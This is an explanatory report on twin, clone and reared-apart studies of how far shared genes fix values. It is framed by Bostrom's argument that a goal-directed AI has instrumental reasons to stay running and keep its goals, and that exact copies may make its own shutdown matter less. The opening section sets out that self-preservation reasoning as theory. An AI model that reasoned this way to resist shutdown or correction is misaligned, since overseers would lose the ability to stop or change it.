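# Identical twins, clonal animals and copied AI systems: how far a shared origin fixes values

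## The question and the measures it needs

Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg and share almost all their DNA. Clonal animals descend from a single parent without any mixing of genes, so a whole brood can share one genome. Copies of an AI system start from the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. All three raise the question of how different the values of two minds become, and how fast, if they start the same and then live differently. Most of what is known about how different they become comes from about a century of twin research. How fast they diverge is harder to study, because it requires measuring the same pairs repeatedly.

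### Why the question matters for AI

One reason to ask this question of AI is an argument about survival. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asked which intermediate aims almost any capable agent would adopt, whatever its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake). An agent with a goal that lies in the future can act to achieve it if it is still running when the time comes, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it doesn't value existence itself. It also has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, since a future self with other goals would work for something else. A sensible agent would still revise its subgoals as it learns.

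People would usually rank survival above preserving their goals, which Bostrom attributes to their wanting survival for its own sake. Software need not be built that way, and it can copy itself exactly. Bostrom concludes that for such an agent, preserving one particular implementation "need not be an important instrumental value", whereas keeping its goals intact is "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". He also imagines agents that swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to count them by their final values than by their bodies or personalities.

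If a program whose final goal is a complete catalogue of the world's beetles has a duplicate, deleting one of the two does not stop the work unless the survivor has since switched to moths. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds at the moment of copying, but after that it also requires the duplicate to keep the same goals. How long the duplicate does so is an empirical question that arguments about rational agents cannot settle. An agent facing shutdown loses little if its copies stay alike for years, but if their goals diverge within days, the duplicate is a poor substitute and the agent's own survival matters again.

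Bostrom himself gives reasons to doubt that goals stay fixed. He writes that the values of a digital mind copied from a human brain could easily become corrupted during copying or later operation. He also describes circumstances in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. For example, an agent that wants others to trust its promises might make keeping promises a final goal and let them check that it has done so. A copy that regularly bargains with strangers has a motive for this change that a copy working alone lacks, so the copies' goals could diverge without any accident or error.

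Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. He gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it. Comparing twins therefore tests what happens to values that people don't try very hard to preserve.

### Values, drift and divergence

In this report, a value is a lasting priority that guides choices. Someone who repeatedly turns down better-paid work to stay near ageing parents has a value. A bad mood, a habit of phoning home on Sundays and an opinion on inheritance tax are not values, though each may partly result from one. The distinction matters especially for copies. Two copies of the beetle program, one in Brazil and one in Finland, would do quite different things all day while their final goal stayed exactly the same. Different behaviour is therefore weak evidence of different values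 unless the circumstances are alike.

Drift is change over time in the values of one individual or copy, and divergence is growth in the difference between two. On a scale from 0 to 100 for the importance a person attaches to tradition, a pair of twins might both score 50 at age twenty, then 65 and 67 at forty. Each has drifted 15 points or more, but they have diverged by only 2. Another pair might also start at 50 but end at 58 and 42. Each of these twins has drifted only 8 points, about half as far as the first pair, but they have diverged by 16.

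Copies can also drift together, for example if a company trains all of them further on the same material. Shared drift and divergence affect Bostrom's argument differently. When copies drift together, they lose the goal the original held at the moment of copying, but shutting one copy down doesn't add to that loss, because that copy would have lost the goal anyway. Only divergence makes one copy a worse substitute for another.

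### Splitting up the differences

Twin researchers divide the differences between people by source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry introduces the idea with an imaginary experiment. One student in a class is 6 feet 2 inches tall and another is 4 feet 2. Both are cloned, and each clone grows up in the other student's surroundings. If each clone ends up as tall as its original, genes made the difference, and if the heights swap, the surroundings did. The most likely result is somewhere in between.

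Nobody can do this with people, so researchers compare twins instead of clones. Identical twins share almost all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* lists other things that both kinds of twins share: conditions in the womb, the family and its social and economic position, and usually the school. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the extra shared DNA is the obvious explanation.

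The measure of likeness is the twin correlation, r, which runs from 0 (twins in a pair are no closer than strangers) to 1 (they always have equal scores). The quantity that researchers divide up is the variance, the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. They split it into three shares that add up to 1:

- h², the heritability, is the share that goes with genetic differences.
- c² is the share from the shared environment, meaning whatever other than genes makes children of one family alike.
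- e² is the share from the nonshared environment, a name for everything left over that makes identical twins who grow up together differ, including chance and errors of measurement.

Identical twins have their genes and their shared environment in common, so their correlation is the sum of the first two shares: rMZ = h² + c². (MZ stands for monozygotic, "from one egg", and DZ for dizygotic, "from two".) Fraternal twins have the shared environment in common but only half of the varying genes, so rDZ = h²/2 + c². Subtract the second equation from the first and the shared environment cancels, leaving half the heritability. The rest is rearrangement:

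h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that the scores of identical twins on some value correlate at 0.50 and those of fraternal twins at 0.28. Then h² is 2 × (0.50 − 0.28) = 0.44, so genetic differences are associated with 44% of the variance. The shared environment, meaning growing up in the same family, accounts for (2 × 0.28) − 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%. The remaining 50% is nonshared variance, which separates even people who had the same genes and the same home. The encyclopedia's example, for height, uses correlations of 0.95 and 0.55, which give 0.80 for h², 0.15 for the shared environment and 0.05 for the nonshared.

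The arithmetic rests on assumptions that do not always hold. One is that the effects of genes add up, each independent of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the geneticist Falconer, after whom the heritability formula is named, introduced the idea informally and then rejected it as inadequate because it leaves out genes that act in combination. This problem shows up when identical twins are more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. In *Genetic Correlates of Psychological Responses to the COVID-19 Crisis*, a study of young adult twins in Britain, the average correlations at the first measurement were 0.35 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives 0.38, which is higher than the identical twins' correlation, so the researchers set the estimate at 0.35, reasoning that heritability cannot exceed that correlation.

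The formulas also assume that fraternal twins have surroundings as similar as identical twins do, and that genes and surroundings vary independently. Dickens and Flynn, cited in the encyclopedia, show how the second assumption can fail. Tall, athletic children get more basketball practice and better coaching, so identical twins who are both tall may both get it, even in separate homes. The coaching makes them more alike, but the formulas attribute that similarity to genes.

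These disputes are serious for research into what genes do. They matter less for how far two individuals with the same start grow apart, because most concern how to divide twins' similarity between h² and c². However it is divided, the two shares add up to rMZ, and 1 − rMZ remains. A trait could have a heritability of zero and still be nearly the same in both twins if families shaped it strongly enough. The identical-twin correlation is therefore the most relevant measure for this question.

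### From a correlation to a gap

A correlation of 0.50 sounds like halfway to identical, but in terms of distance it is a good deal less. Assume that scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of σ. Each twin's score has a variance of σ², and the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), since whatever the twins have in common drops out when one score is taken from the other. The average size of a normally distributed difference is its standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.80. Multiplying out:

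average gap = 2σ√((1 − r)/π)

For two strangers, r is 0 and the expected gap is about 1.13σ. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so the expected gap between strangers is 16.9 points, and PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* gives about 17 for two unrelated people picked at random. The twins' gap divided by the strangers' gap is √(1 − r).

| Twin correlation | Average gap, as a share of the gap between strangers |
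|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 71% |
| 0.625 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 22% |

Identical twins who correlate at 0.50 are still, on average, 71% as far apart as two people with no connection. If one such pair of twins and one pair of strangers are picked at random, the twins will be further apart about two times in five. The correlation has to reach 0.75 for the average gap between twins to be half that between strangers.

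Some of that gap is not real. People answer a questionnaire a little differently from one week to the next, and as *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* points out, the quantity 1 − rMZ mixes measurement error with true differences and cannot by itself separate them. Researchers can estimate the error by giving the same people the same questionnaire twice. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, which means that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people and 20% is noise. The noise in one twin's answers has nothing to do with the noise in the other's, so it adds to the variance without adding to the resemblance. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability removes it:

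0.50 / 0.8 = 0.625

In the worked example, the correction raises heritability from 0.44 to 0.55 and reduces the nonshared part from 0.50 to 0.375. The gap between twins falls from 71% to 61% of the gap between strangers, which is corrected in the same way.

If pairs of people with exactly the same values answered a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8, their scores would correlate at 0.8, and measurement error alone would make them seem 45% as far apart as strangers. Evidence that twins or copies have diverged must show a larger difference than this.

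The correction can also mislead. If researchers leave several years between the two questionnaires, they will count real drift as noise, and the corrected correlation will be too high. Errors are also not always independent. In the parenting study, identical twins and their parents both reported how positively the mothers treated the twins. In one group the twins' reports correlated at 0.61 and the parents' at 0.88. By the square-root rule, those correlations imply gaps of 62% and 35% for the same households. The researchers note that parents tended to describe their treatment of the twins as more similar than the twins found it. When one parent rates both children, the same misjudgement affects both scores, and dividing by the reliability does not remove it.

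### What everyone shares

Twin correlations can track divergence if the same pairs are measured several times, but they cannot detect a change that moves everybody by the same amount, because a correlation compares pairs with one another. The British twin study measured its pairs before and during the 2020 lockdown, a large shock common to the whole population. The average correlation for identical twins was 0.35 before and 0.31 during, and for fraternal twins it was 0.16 both times. The gap between identical twins went from 81% to 83% of the gap between strangers. The study used psychological measures rather than measures of values, but the point about method applies to both. Correlations this stable are compatible with everyone having changed a great deal or hardly at all, and average scores are also needed to tell which.

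Heritability has the same limitation. It is the genetic variance divided by the total variance in one population at one time. If genes and surroundings each contribute 4 units of variance, heritability is 0.50. If the surroundings become more uniform and contribute only 1 unit, it rises to 0.80 without a change in anybody's genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained in 1974 that people mistake such figures for facts about individuals. For example, a heritability of 0.44 does not mean that 44% of a person's respect for tradition comes from their genes.

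Heritability is the ratio of genetic variance to total variance, and a trait that everyone in the population shares adds nothing to either. Binocular vision is entirely inherited, but its heritability is close to zero because almost everyone has it. If there are values that nearly all people hold, a twin study will find almost no variation in them to correlate, so its results won't show whether the genetic influence on those values is strong or weak.

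Bostrom remarks that the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we judge by the range of human beings. Among all possible minds, the two are very similar. The strangers in a twin study are similar in this sense too, so the gap between twins, at 71% of the gap between strangers, may be small in absolute terms. The correlation also depends on the choice of strangers. If the same twins, with the same gap between them, were part of a population whose scores were spread twice as widely, a correlation of 0.50 would become 0.875. Anyone who wants to express the distance between two copies of an AI system in this way first has to decide whether to compare them with other AI models or with people.

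## Twin studies that compare identical with fraternal pairs

The twin method requires a score for each person on the trait being studied. Height can be measured with a tape measure, but for values researchers rely on what people report about their own priorities, and part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they ask.

### How researchers measure values

Most of these studies use a scheme that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It contains ten basic values, nine of which fall into four groups:

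- Self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) and universalism (the welfare of everyone).
- Self-enhancement: power and achievement.
- Openness to change: self-direction and stimulation.
- Conservation: tradition, conformity and security.

The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness opposite conservation. People who put great weight on one value tend to put more weight on its neighbours and less on the values opposite it. Someone who values conformity highly, for example, usually puts less weight on self-direction.

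The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values with 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes taking risks and is always looking for adventure. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings, so someone who rates every portrait 5 scores zero on everything. This is reasonable if values are priorities, because that person has not ranked any value above another.

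In the older Rokeach Value Survey, from 1973, respondents rank 18 desirable end states, such as mature love, and then 18 ways of behaving, such as being forgiving. Moving one item up a list pushes another down. Both instruments measure the priorities people claim to have, not what they do.

### What the studies found

Twito and Knafo-Noam, in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), reviewed all the published twin studies of values and sorted the results into Schwartz's four groups of values. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the nonshared environment contributed to every value.

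That range is wide enough for readers to conclude either that genes have a modest effect on values or that they almost determine them. The individual studies help to explain why it is so wide.

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, 62 of them identical. Each child sorted 20 cartoons, two for each of Schwartz's values, into five levels of importance. Different experimenters tested the two twins separately, so neither could copy the other. For self-enhancement, the correlation was 0.45 between identical twins and 0.28 between fraternal twins. Applying the formulas in the previous section gives estimates of 0.34 for heritability, 0.11 for shared environment and 0.55 for nonshared environment. The researchers' full statistical model gave almost the same figures.

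Their headline figures for self-enhancement are different, at 47% for genes and 53% for the nonshared environment. This is because the researchers dropped the shared environment after finding that the model fitted the data about as well without it. Twin researchers do this routinely because they prefer the simplest model that fits, but in a small sample it can lead them to attribute a real family effect to genes. The same procedure gave heritabilities of 29% for self-transcendence and 31% for conservation, with the nonshared environment accounting for the other 71% and 69%.

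The estimated heritability of openness to change was zero, with 19% of the variance attributed to the shared environment and 81% to the nonshared environment. Identical twins correlated at 0.19 and fraternal twins at 0.20. Genes could still influence openness to change at age seven, because the 95% confidence interval for heritability in the full model ran from 0 to 40%.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and most of their parents. The families received by post a shortened Portrait Values Questionnaire that covered eight of the ten values. Correlations between identical twins ranged from 0.19 for security to 0.50 for benevolence. On average across the eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the variance and the nonshared environment for 65%.

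By including the twins' parents, researchers can test whether children take their values from the people who raise them. A parent and child share half of the DNA that varies between people, as fraternal twins do on average. If the resemblance comes from genes alone, and the effects of genes add up, parent and child should correlate at about half the heritability. Self-direction has a heritability of 0.39, so the expected correlation is about 0.20. The four observed correlations, for mothers and fathers with girls and boys, were between 0.13 and 0.23, so little of the resemblance is left for parents' example and instruction to explain. Averaged over all eight values, the environment that parents provided accounted for about 1% of the variance.

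This does not show that parents have no influence. If a father's lectures on thrift make one twin careful and the other extravagant, the model counts the effect as nonshared environment. The model also misses anything nearly all parents teach, and in this study both parents and children put power last and rated benevolence near the top.

*A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) studied Canadian adult volunteers with an average age of 24. Its genetic analysis covered 93 identical and 50 same-sex fraternal pairs and grouped the Rokeach rankings into seven scales. Heritability ranged from 36% for enjoyment to 63% for prosocial values, and nonshared environment accounted for the remaining variation. In 2008, Schermer and another group had used the Portrait Values Questionnaire and found lower heritability, from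 10.8% to 38% for nine of the ten values. A purely environmental model best fit the tenth, achievement.

Averaging the published correlations over the scales in each study, and converting them with the square-root rule from the previous section, allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Age | Identical and same-sex fraternal pairs | Average correlation, identical | Average correlation, fraternal | Gap between identical twins, as a share of the gap between strangers | The same for fraternal twins |
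|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | 7 | 62 and 112 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 82% | 90% |
| Kandler and colleagues | 7 to 11 | 138 and 132 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 80% | 91% |
| Schermer and colleagues | 24 on average | 93 and 50 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 72% | 91% |

Identical twins who grow up together differ in their answers about values roughly three-quarters to four-fifths as much as strangers do, and fraternal twins about nine-tenths as much. Sharing all their genes rather than half brings twins' answers closer, but by less than the heritability figures might suggest.

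### Why the estimates vary so much

Small samples explain some of the spread. For self-transcendence, the Israeli estimate of 29% has a confidence interval from 7% to 48%, so two equally good studies of that size could easily report 15% and 45%. Reporting only significant results also raises the range, because in a small study only a large estimate reaches significance. The lowest figure in Schermer's 2008 study is 10.8%, well under the 24.5% at the bottom of the review's range.

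Heritability estimates also depend on how broad the measure is. When Kandler and colleagues combined the same children's answers to the portraits into Schwartz's two broad dimensions, heritability rose from an average of 26% to 47% for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement and 41% for openness versus conservation. A score based on many answers is more reliable than one based on three or four, and twin models count the noise in narrow scales as nonshared environment.

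Kandler and colleagues also corrected for measurement error directly. The average heritability rose to 37% and the nonshared part fell from 65% to 50%, which reduces the gap between identical twins from 80% to about 71% of the gap between strangers. They estimated the error from how closely a respondent's answers to different portraits of the same value agreed. This method catches misread questions and vague wording but not a bad mood, which can shift all of a child's answers at once. Some of the remaining 50% may therefore reflect each child's mood on the day they filled in the form.

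The correction fails with rankings. In Schermer and colleagues' data, the security scale had an internal consistency of 0.17, yet identical twins correlated on it at 0.47. Dividing 0.47 by 0.17 gives a corrected correlation of 2.8, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. Ranking one item higher pushes others lower, so ranked items agree poorly with one another even when the ranking as a whole is meaningful. Internal consistency therefore badly understates how reliable such a scale is.

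### Moral foundations and moral principles

Other studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested Australian twins and found that the foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory, replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that the very short questionnaire Smith's group had improvised for the first round, around 2008, measured the foundations poorly. He argued that the data could therefore show nothing about stability and little about heritability.

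A later reanalysis, designed to produce higher estimates of genetic influence, got 12% to 14% from a ten-question version and 23% to 24% from a twenty-question version. The increase is in the direction expected if measurement error lowers estimates from shorter questionnaires. But models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using a latent-variable model, in which each answer is partly the product of an underlying trait and partly noise specific to that question. They treat what the answers have in common as the trait and estimate its heritability. Zakharin and Bates (2022) did this in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, using two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. Heritability was 49% for the "individualising" concerns (care and fairness), 66% for the "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity), and 40% for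 a general factor common to all five.

These figures are high for morality, but a smaller German analysis that used latent variables with 273 pairs found nearly the opposite pattern. Genes accounted for 76% of the variance in care and 44% in fairness, while the environment accounted for most of the variance in loyalty (26% shared, 62% nonshared) and authority (33% shared, 67% nonshared). Removing measurement noise therefore does not make the studies agree. In the German sample, identical twins would be about 46% as far apart as strangers on care and about 82% on authority, so a single figure for "moral values" would not describe either.

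*Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes the most recent of these studies, in which Timothy Bates analysed answers about moral principles from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence, a commitment to everyone's wellbeing without favourites, and 42% for instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt or coerce some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, and growing up in the same household made little difference to either. Impartial beneficence is close to a value in the sense of a lasting priority, while instrumental harm is further from one because it concerns which means a person will accept.

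### Values beside other traits

In 2015 Tina Polderman and colleagues pooled half a century of twin research, covering 2,748 publications and more than 14 million twin pairs. In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, Stewart-Williams concludes from their analysis that every trait is partly heritable and that the home people grow up in has surprisingly little effect on how they turn out. Values fit both conclusions, except possibly loyalty, authority and purity.

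Personality is a closer comparison because it is also measured by questionnaire. According to Schermer and colleagues, genes account for about half of the observed variance in personality, and the nonshared environment accounts for about half. On their own seven value scales, genes account for an average of 46% of the variance. The uncorrected figure for the German children is much lower, at 26%, but the children were younger and their scales were short. On this evidence, adults' values are about as heritable as their personalities, although psychologists have often attributed values to upbringing and culture.

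The psychologist Eric Turkheimer called the pooled study "a massive, overwhelming confirmation of what we already knew". He wrote that the hard question is why identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins. Pooling thousands of studies that share an assumption does not test that assumption.

### Do families treat identical twins more alike?

By the early 1960s most twin researchers accepted that identical twins have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins, although the heritability formulas assume that both have equally similar surroundings. *The Twin Research Debate in American Criminology*, which sides with the critics of twin research, cites a schizophrenia study of 117 pairs in which 90% of identical pairs had experienced confusion of identity in childhood, against 10% of fraternal pairs. It also cites a 1976 Norwegian study of crime in which Dalgard and Kringlen rated 42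 of 49 identical pairs as strongly or very strongly attached to each other, against 32 of 89 fraternal pairs. They found that identical twins more often acted as a unit and so committed crimes together.

In 2014 the criminologists Callie Burt and Ronald Simons called on their field to abandon heritability studies, partly for this reason. The critic Jay Joseph goes further in Mad in America's *Twin Studies are Still in Trouble*, arguing that the greater similarity of identical twins is easily explained without genes.

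Defenders of the method have two main replies. One is that identical twins create similar surroundings for themselves by behaving alike. For instance, twins whose genes make them both sociable both get invited to parties. Joseph objects that this is circular, since it assumes the genetic influence that the twin comparison is supposed to demonstrate. He is right that the argument can't show that genes have an influence, but it does describe a plausible way for them to act if they have any. Kandler and colleagues accept that their own genetic estimates may include effects of this kind.

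The other reply is that only surroundings relevant to the trait matter. Dressing twins alike, for example, should not affect their attitude to power. This reply is weaker than it sounds when the trait is a value. J. C. Barnes and colleagues, who defended twin research against Burt and Simons, concede that identical twins more often have the same circle of friends and attend classes together, and Kandler and colleagues consider friends a likely influence on children's values. However, identical twins may choose the same friends because they already want the same things.

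Researchers have tried to test the equal environments assumption by measuring how similarly families treat twins, for example whether a pair shared a bedroom, friends or clothes. They usually find that identical twins have more similar surroundings, but generally conclude that the twin method is still valid. The sociologist Jacob Felson judged the bias "likely modest". Critics reply that bedrooms and clothes are poor measures of the attachment between twins, which may matter more. Turkheimer grants that the assumption is false but says that "it doesn't really matter", since statistical assumptions are always false.

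How much it matters depends on the size of the bias. Suppose that being treated more alike adds an amount δ to the correlation between identical twins:

rMZ = h² + c² + δ

Putting this into the formulas shows where the extra amount goes:

estimated h² = h² + 2δ

estimated c² = c² − δ

estimated e² = e² − δ

The error in heritability is twice the bias in the correlation. The average correlations for the German children, 0.36 for identical pairs and 0.17 for fraternal pairs, give an estimated heritability of 0.38. A bias of 0.05 would reduce that estimate by about a quarter, to 0.28, and a bias of 0.19 would reduce it to zero, which is Joseph's position.

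Barnes and colleagues argue that another error offsets this one. People tend to marry people like themselves, which makes their fraternal twins more alike genetically and so lowers the heritability estimate. In Kandler and colleagues' data, the twins' parents correlated at about 0.22 on openness against conservation. Under their model, that would make a true heritability of 0.40 look like 0.31, about enough to cancel a bias of 0.045. But the parents did not significantly resemble each other on benevolence, power, achievement or self-direction, so the offset is largely missing for these values, which include those with the highest heritabilities in the study.

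Some of the high estimates also have the problem noted earlier, that identical twins are more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. On achievement, the German identical twins correlated at 0.49 and same-sex fraternal twins at 0.04, although opposite-sex pairs reached 0.20. On Schermer and colleagues' prosocial scale the correlations were 0.68 and 0.06, from which the simple formula gives an impossible heritability of 124%. With 50 fraternal pairs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance may be partly responsible. *We still do not understand family resemblance* offers two other explanations for the same pattern in other traits. Genes may act in combinations that only identical twins share in full, or identical twins may become more alike by imitating each other. Kandler and colleagues modelled the extra similarity as a genetic effect, but their data can't exclude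 imitation.

Studies that estimate genetic influence from DNA also suggest caution about twin estimates. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* reports that DNA studies put the heritability of height at 45%, while twin studies put it at 70% to 80%. For behavioural problems the figures are 6% and 58%. Joseph argues from the poor results of gene searches that genes for differences in behaviour are unlikely to exist. Turkheimer answers that large studies have now found many DNA variants linked to height, schizophrenia and educational achievement. The comparison gives more reason to doubt high twin estimates than to doubt that genes have any influence, and there is no obvious reason to trust high twin estimates for values more than those for other traits.

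None of this changes the correlation between identical twins, only how much of their resemblance comes from shared genes. The gap between the German identical twins is 80% of the gap between strangers, whether they resemble each other because of genes or because of shared friends and imitation. If Joseph is right, two people with the same genes and quite separate lives would differ nearly as much as strangers.

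### What a single set of scores leaves open

Each of the three studies in the table measured its twins once. A correlation of 0.36 at age nine could mean that the twins already differed that much before they started school and stayed that way, or equally that they were much more alike at five and are still growing apart. The adult twins in the table are more alike than the children. This may be because identical twins' values converge as they grow up, or only because the adults ranked words in Canada while the children sorted pictures in Israel or rated portraits in Germany. Among the studies that Uzefovsky and colleagues discuss, only one had followed twins' values over time, and it dealt with religious values.

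The causes of the gap are also unclear. Kandler and colleagues suggest that identical twins may have different friends, live through different events and interpret the same parent differently. Any of these might explain why one twin comes to care about power and the other about adventure, but the researchers measured none of them, and the nonshared remainder would look the same if chance events before birth had caused the differences.

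The twins in these studies live together or grew up together. This may make them more alike, if they talk over what matters and adopt each other's opinions, or less alike, if each wants to be different from the other. The correlation between identical twins from the same home includes both effects. Comparing it with the correlation for fraternal twins does not remove them, because identical twins are usually closer to each other.

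## Identical twins brought up in different families

Twins who grow up in different families and never meet cannot copy each other or try to be different. Researchers cannot separate twins for an experiment, but illness, poverty and adoption have separated some, and psychologists have looked for such pairs since at least the 1930s.

### What separation is meant to isolate

Identical twins who grow up together correlate at h² + c², the genetic share of the variance plus the share from the home. If each twin goes to a different home, and the two homes are no more alike than any two picked at random, the home no longer makes the twins alike and its share drops out. With rMZA for identical twins reared apart and rMZT for identical twins reared together:

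rMZA = h²

rMZT − rMZA = c²

If identical twins raised apart share only their genes, a researcher can estimate the heritability of a trait from the correlation between them. This method doesn't need fraternal twins, so it avoids the disputed assumption that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings. The psychologist Nancy Segal made this argument in 2012, writing that a correlation of 0.50 between separated identical twins "directly estimates the heritability" of a personality trait. *Studies of Reared-Apart (Separated) Twins*, a critical article from Mad in America, quotes the passage.

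Separated twins also share a womb, a date of birth and a face, and often a good deal more. The most obvious problem is that their homes may be alike. If p is the correlation between the two homes in whatever affects the trait, the equations become:

rMZA = h² + p·c²

rMZT − rMZA = (1 − p)·c²

If heritability is 0.40, the share from the home is 0.20 and p is 0.5, twins reared apart will correlate at 0.50 and twins reared together at 0.60. A researcher who assumes p is zero will conclude that heritability is 0.50 and the home contributes 0.10, which overstates the effect of genes and understates the effect of the home by half.

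### The Minnesota study

The psychologist Thomas Bouchard began the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart in 1979, after hearing about twin brothers, both named James, who had grown up in different adoptive families in Ohio and had just met again. Segal, who worked on the project for nine years, gives its final size as 137 pairs, 81 of them identical (*Twins Reared Together and Apart*, 2017). Joseph reports that 45% of the pairs came from the United States and 32% from England, and that most were volunteers who responded to media appeals or coverage (*A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ*, 2022).

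Each pair spent a week taking psychological and physiological tests. *Sources of human psychological differences* (Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues, 1990), published when the sample contained 56 identical and 30 fraternal pairs, reports the best-known results. On average, the identical twins were 41 years old when tested, had spent 5.1 months together before their separation and had first met again 30 years later, about ten years before the tests. Their total contact averaged 112.5 weeks but ranged from one week to 1,233, or more than 23 years.

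The article compared these pairs with identical twins reared together. Joseph reprints the correlations:

| Measure | Identical twins reared apart | Identical twins reared together |
|---|---|---|
| Personality (Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Personality (California Psychological Inventory) | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Interests (Strong Campbell Interest Inventory) | 0.39 | 0.48 |
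| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Social attitudes (Traditionalism scale) | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The Traditionalism scale, which measures attachment to conventional morals and authority, is the closest of these to a measure of values. By the square-root rule, separated twins were 69% as far apart on it as strangers, and twins reared together were 71% as far apart. On interests, the figures were 78% for separated twins and 72% for twins reared together, the only measure in the table on which separate homes made a noticeable difference. The 71% for traditionalism is close to the 72% reported in the previous section for Canadian adults who ranked values.

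Separated twins should be less alike than twins raised together if living together makes twins imitate each other, and more alike if rivalry pushes them apart. On most of these measures the two groups were about equally alike, so either both effects are small or they happen to cancel out.

The samples are too small to be sure of this. *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) covered 217 identical pairs reared together but only 44 reared apart. With 44 pairs, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.69, so the gap between separated twins could be anywhere from 56% to 87% of the gap between strangers. A moderate effect of the home could easily be missing from the table by chance.

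### Religious values

Waller and colleagues (1990), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, looked at religion in more detail. They gave five scales to 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs reared apart:

- Religious Values, from the Allport-Vernon-Lindzey Study of Values, an older questionnaire that makes respondents weigh several kinds of value against one another.
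- Religious Fundamentalism, a set of questions from a long clinical questionnaire, the MMPI.
- Religious Interest, from the Strong Campbell inventory that also appears in the table above.
- Leisure Time Religious Interest, about religious activities in people's spare time.
- Occupational Religious Interest, about religious work.

Statistical models attribute about 50% of the observed variance on each of the five scales to genes. Only the Religious Values scale directly measures priorities. The fundamentalism scale is closer to a measure of beliefs, and the other three measure what people like doing or would like to do for a living. If genes do account for half of the variance on the Religious Values scale and nothing else makes separated twins alike, such twins would still be 71% as far apart on it as strangers, on average.

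The researchers also compared the separated pairs with 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs reared together, but the twins reared together took only the leisure and occupational scales. The estimate for the Religious Values scale therefore comes from the 84 separated pairs alone. The 31 fraternal pairs among them add little precision. If heritability is 50%, their correlation should be about 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.17, so an observed correlation near zero or near 0.45 would not be surprising.

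A later analysis by Bouchard, McGue and colleagues, *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness*, used 35 identical and 37 fraternal pairs reared apart. Heritability was 0.43 for intrinsic religiousness (religion as an end in itself) and 0.39 for extrinsic religiousness (religion as a means to something else, such as company or comfort). These figures are a little lower than Waller's but broadly agree with them. They are not an independent check, because they come from the same Minnesota project.

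All of these scales measure how much religion matters to someone, not which religion it is. Separated twins, one a devout Catholic and the other a devout Baptist, could have the same scores. Genes might influence how strongly a person commits to something while upbringing determines what that something is, and a study of this kind would show only the genetic influence.

### One pair in two countries

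Most separated twins grow up in the same country, so their homes share a national culture. Segal and Hur (2022), in *Personality traits, mental abilities and other individual differences*, studied a pair of identical sisters raised in different countries.

*Psychologists found a “striking” difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart* (Dolan, 2022) describes how the sisters were separated and reunited. They were born in Seoul in 1974 and lived together until the age of two, when one of them got lost at a market while out with her grandmother. She ended up in a hospital about 100 miles away with measles, then in foster care, and finally with an adoptive family in the United States. Her parents handed out flyers and appeared on a television programme for missing persons, but never found her. In 2018 she gave a DNA sample to a Korean programme that reunites families. Through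 it she found her mother and a twin sister she had not known about, and the sisters met in 2021.

The sister who stayed in South Korea described a stable, supportive and cohesive family, while the sister in the United States described a stricter, more religious home with more conflict. On the cultural values questionnaire, the American twin leaned towards individualism and favoured personal autonomy and equality. The Korean twin leaned towards vertical collectivism, which means putting the group first and accepting differences of rank within it.

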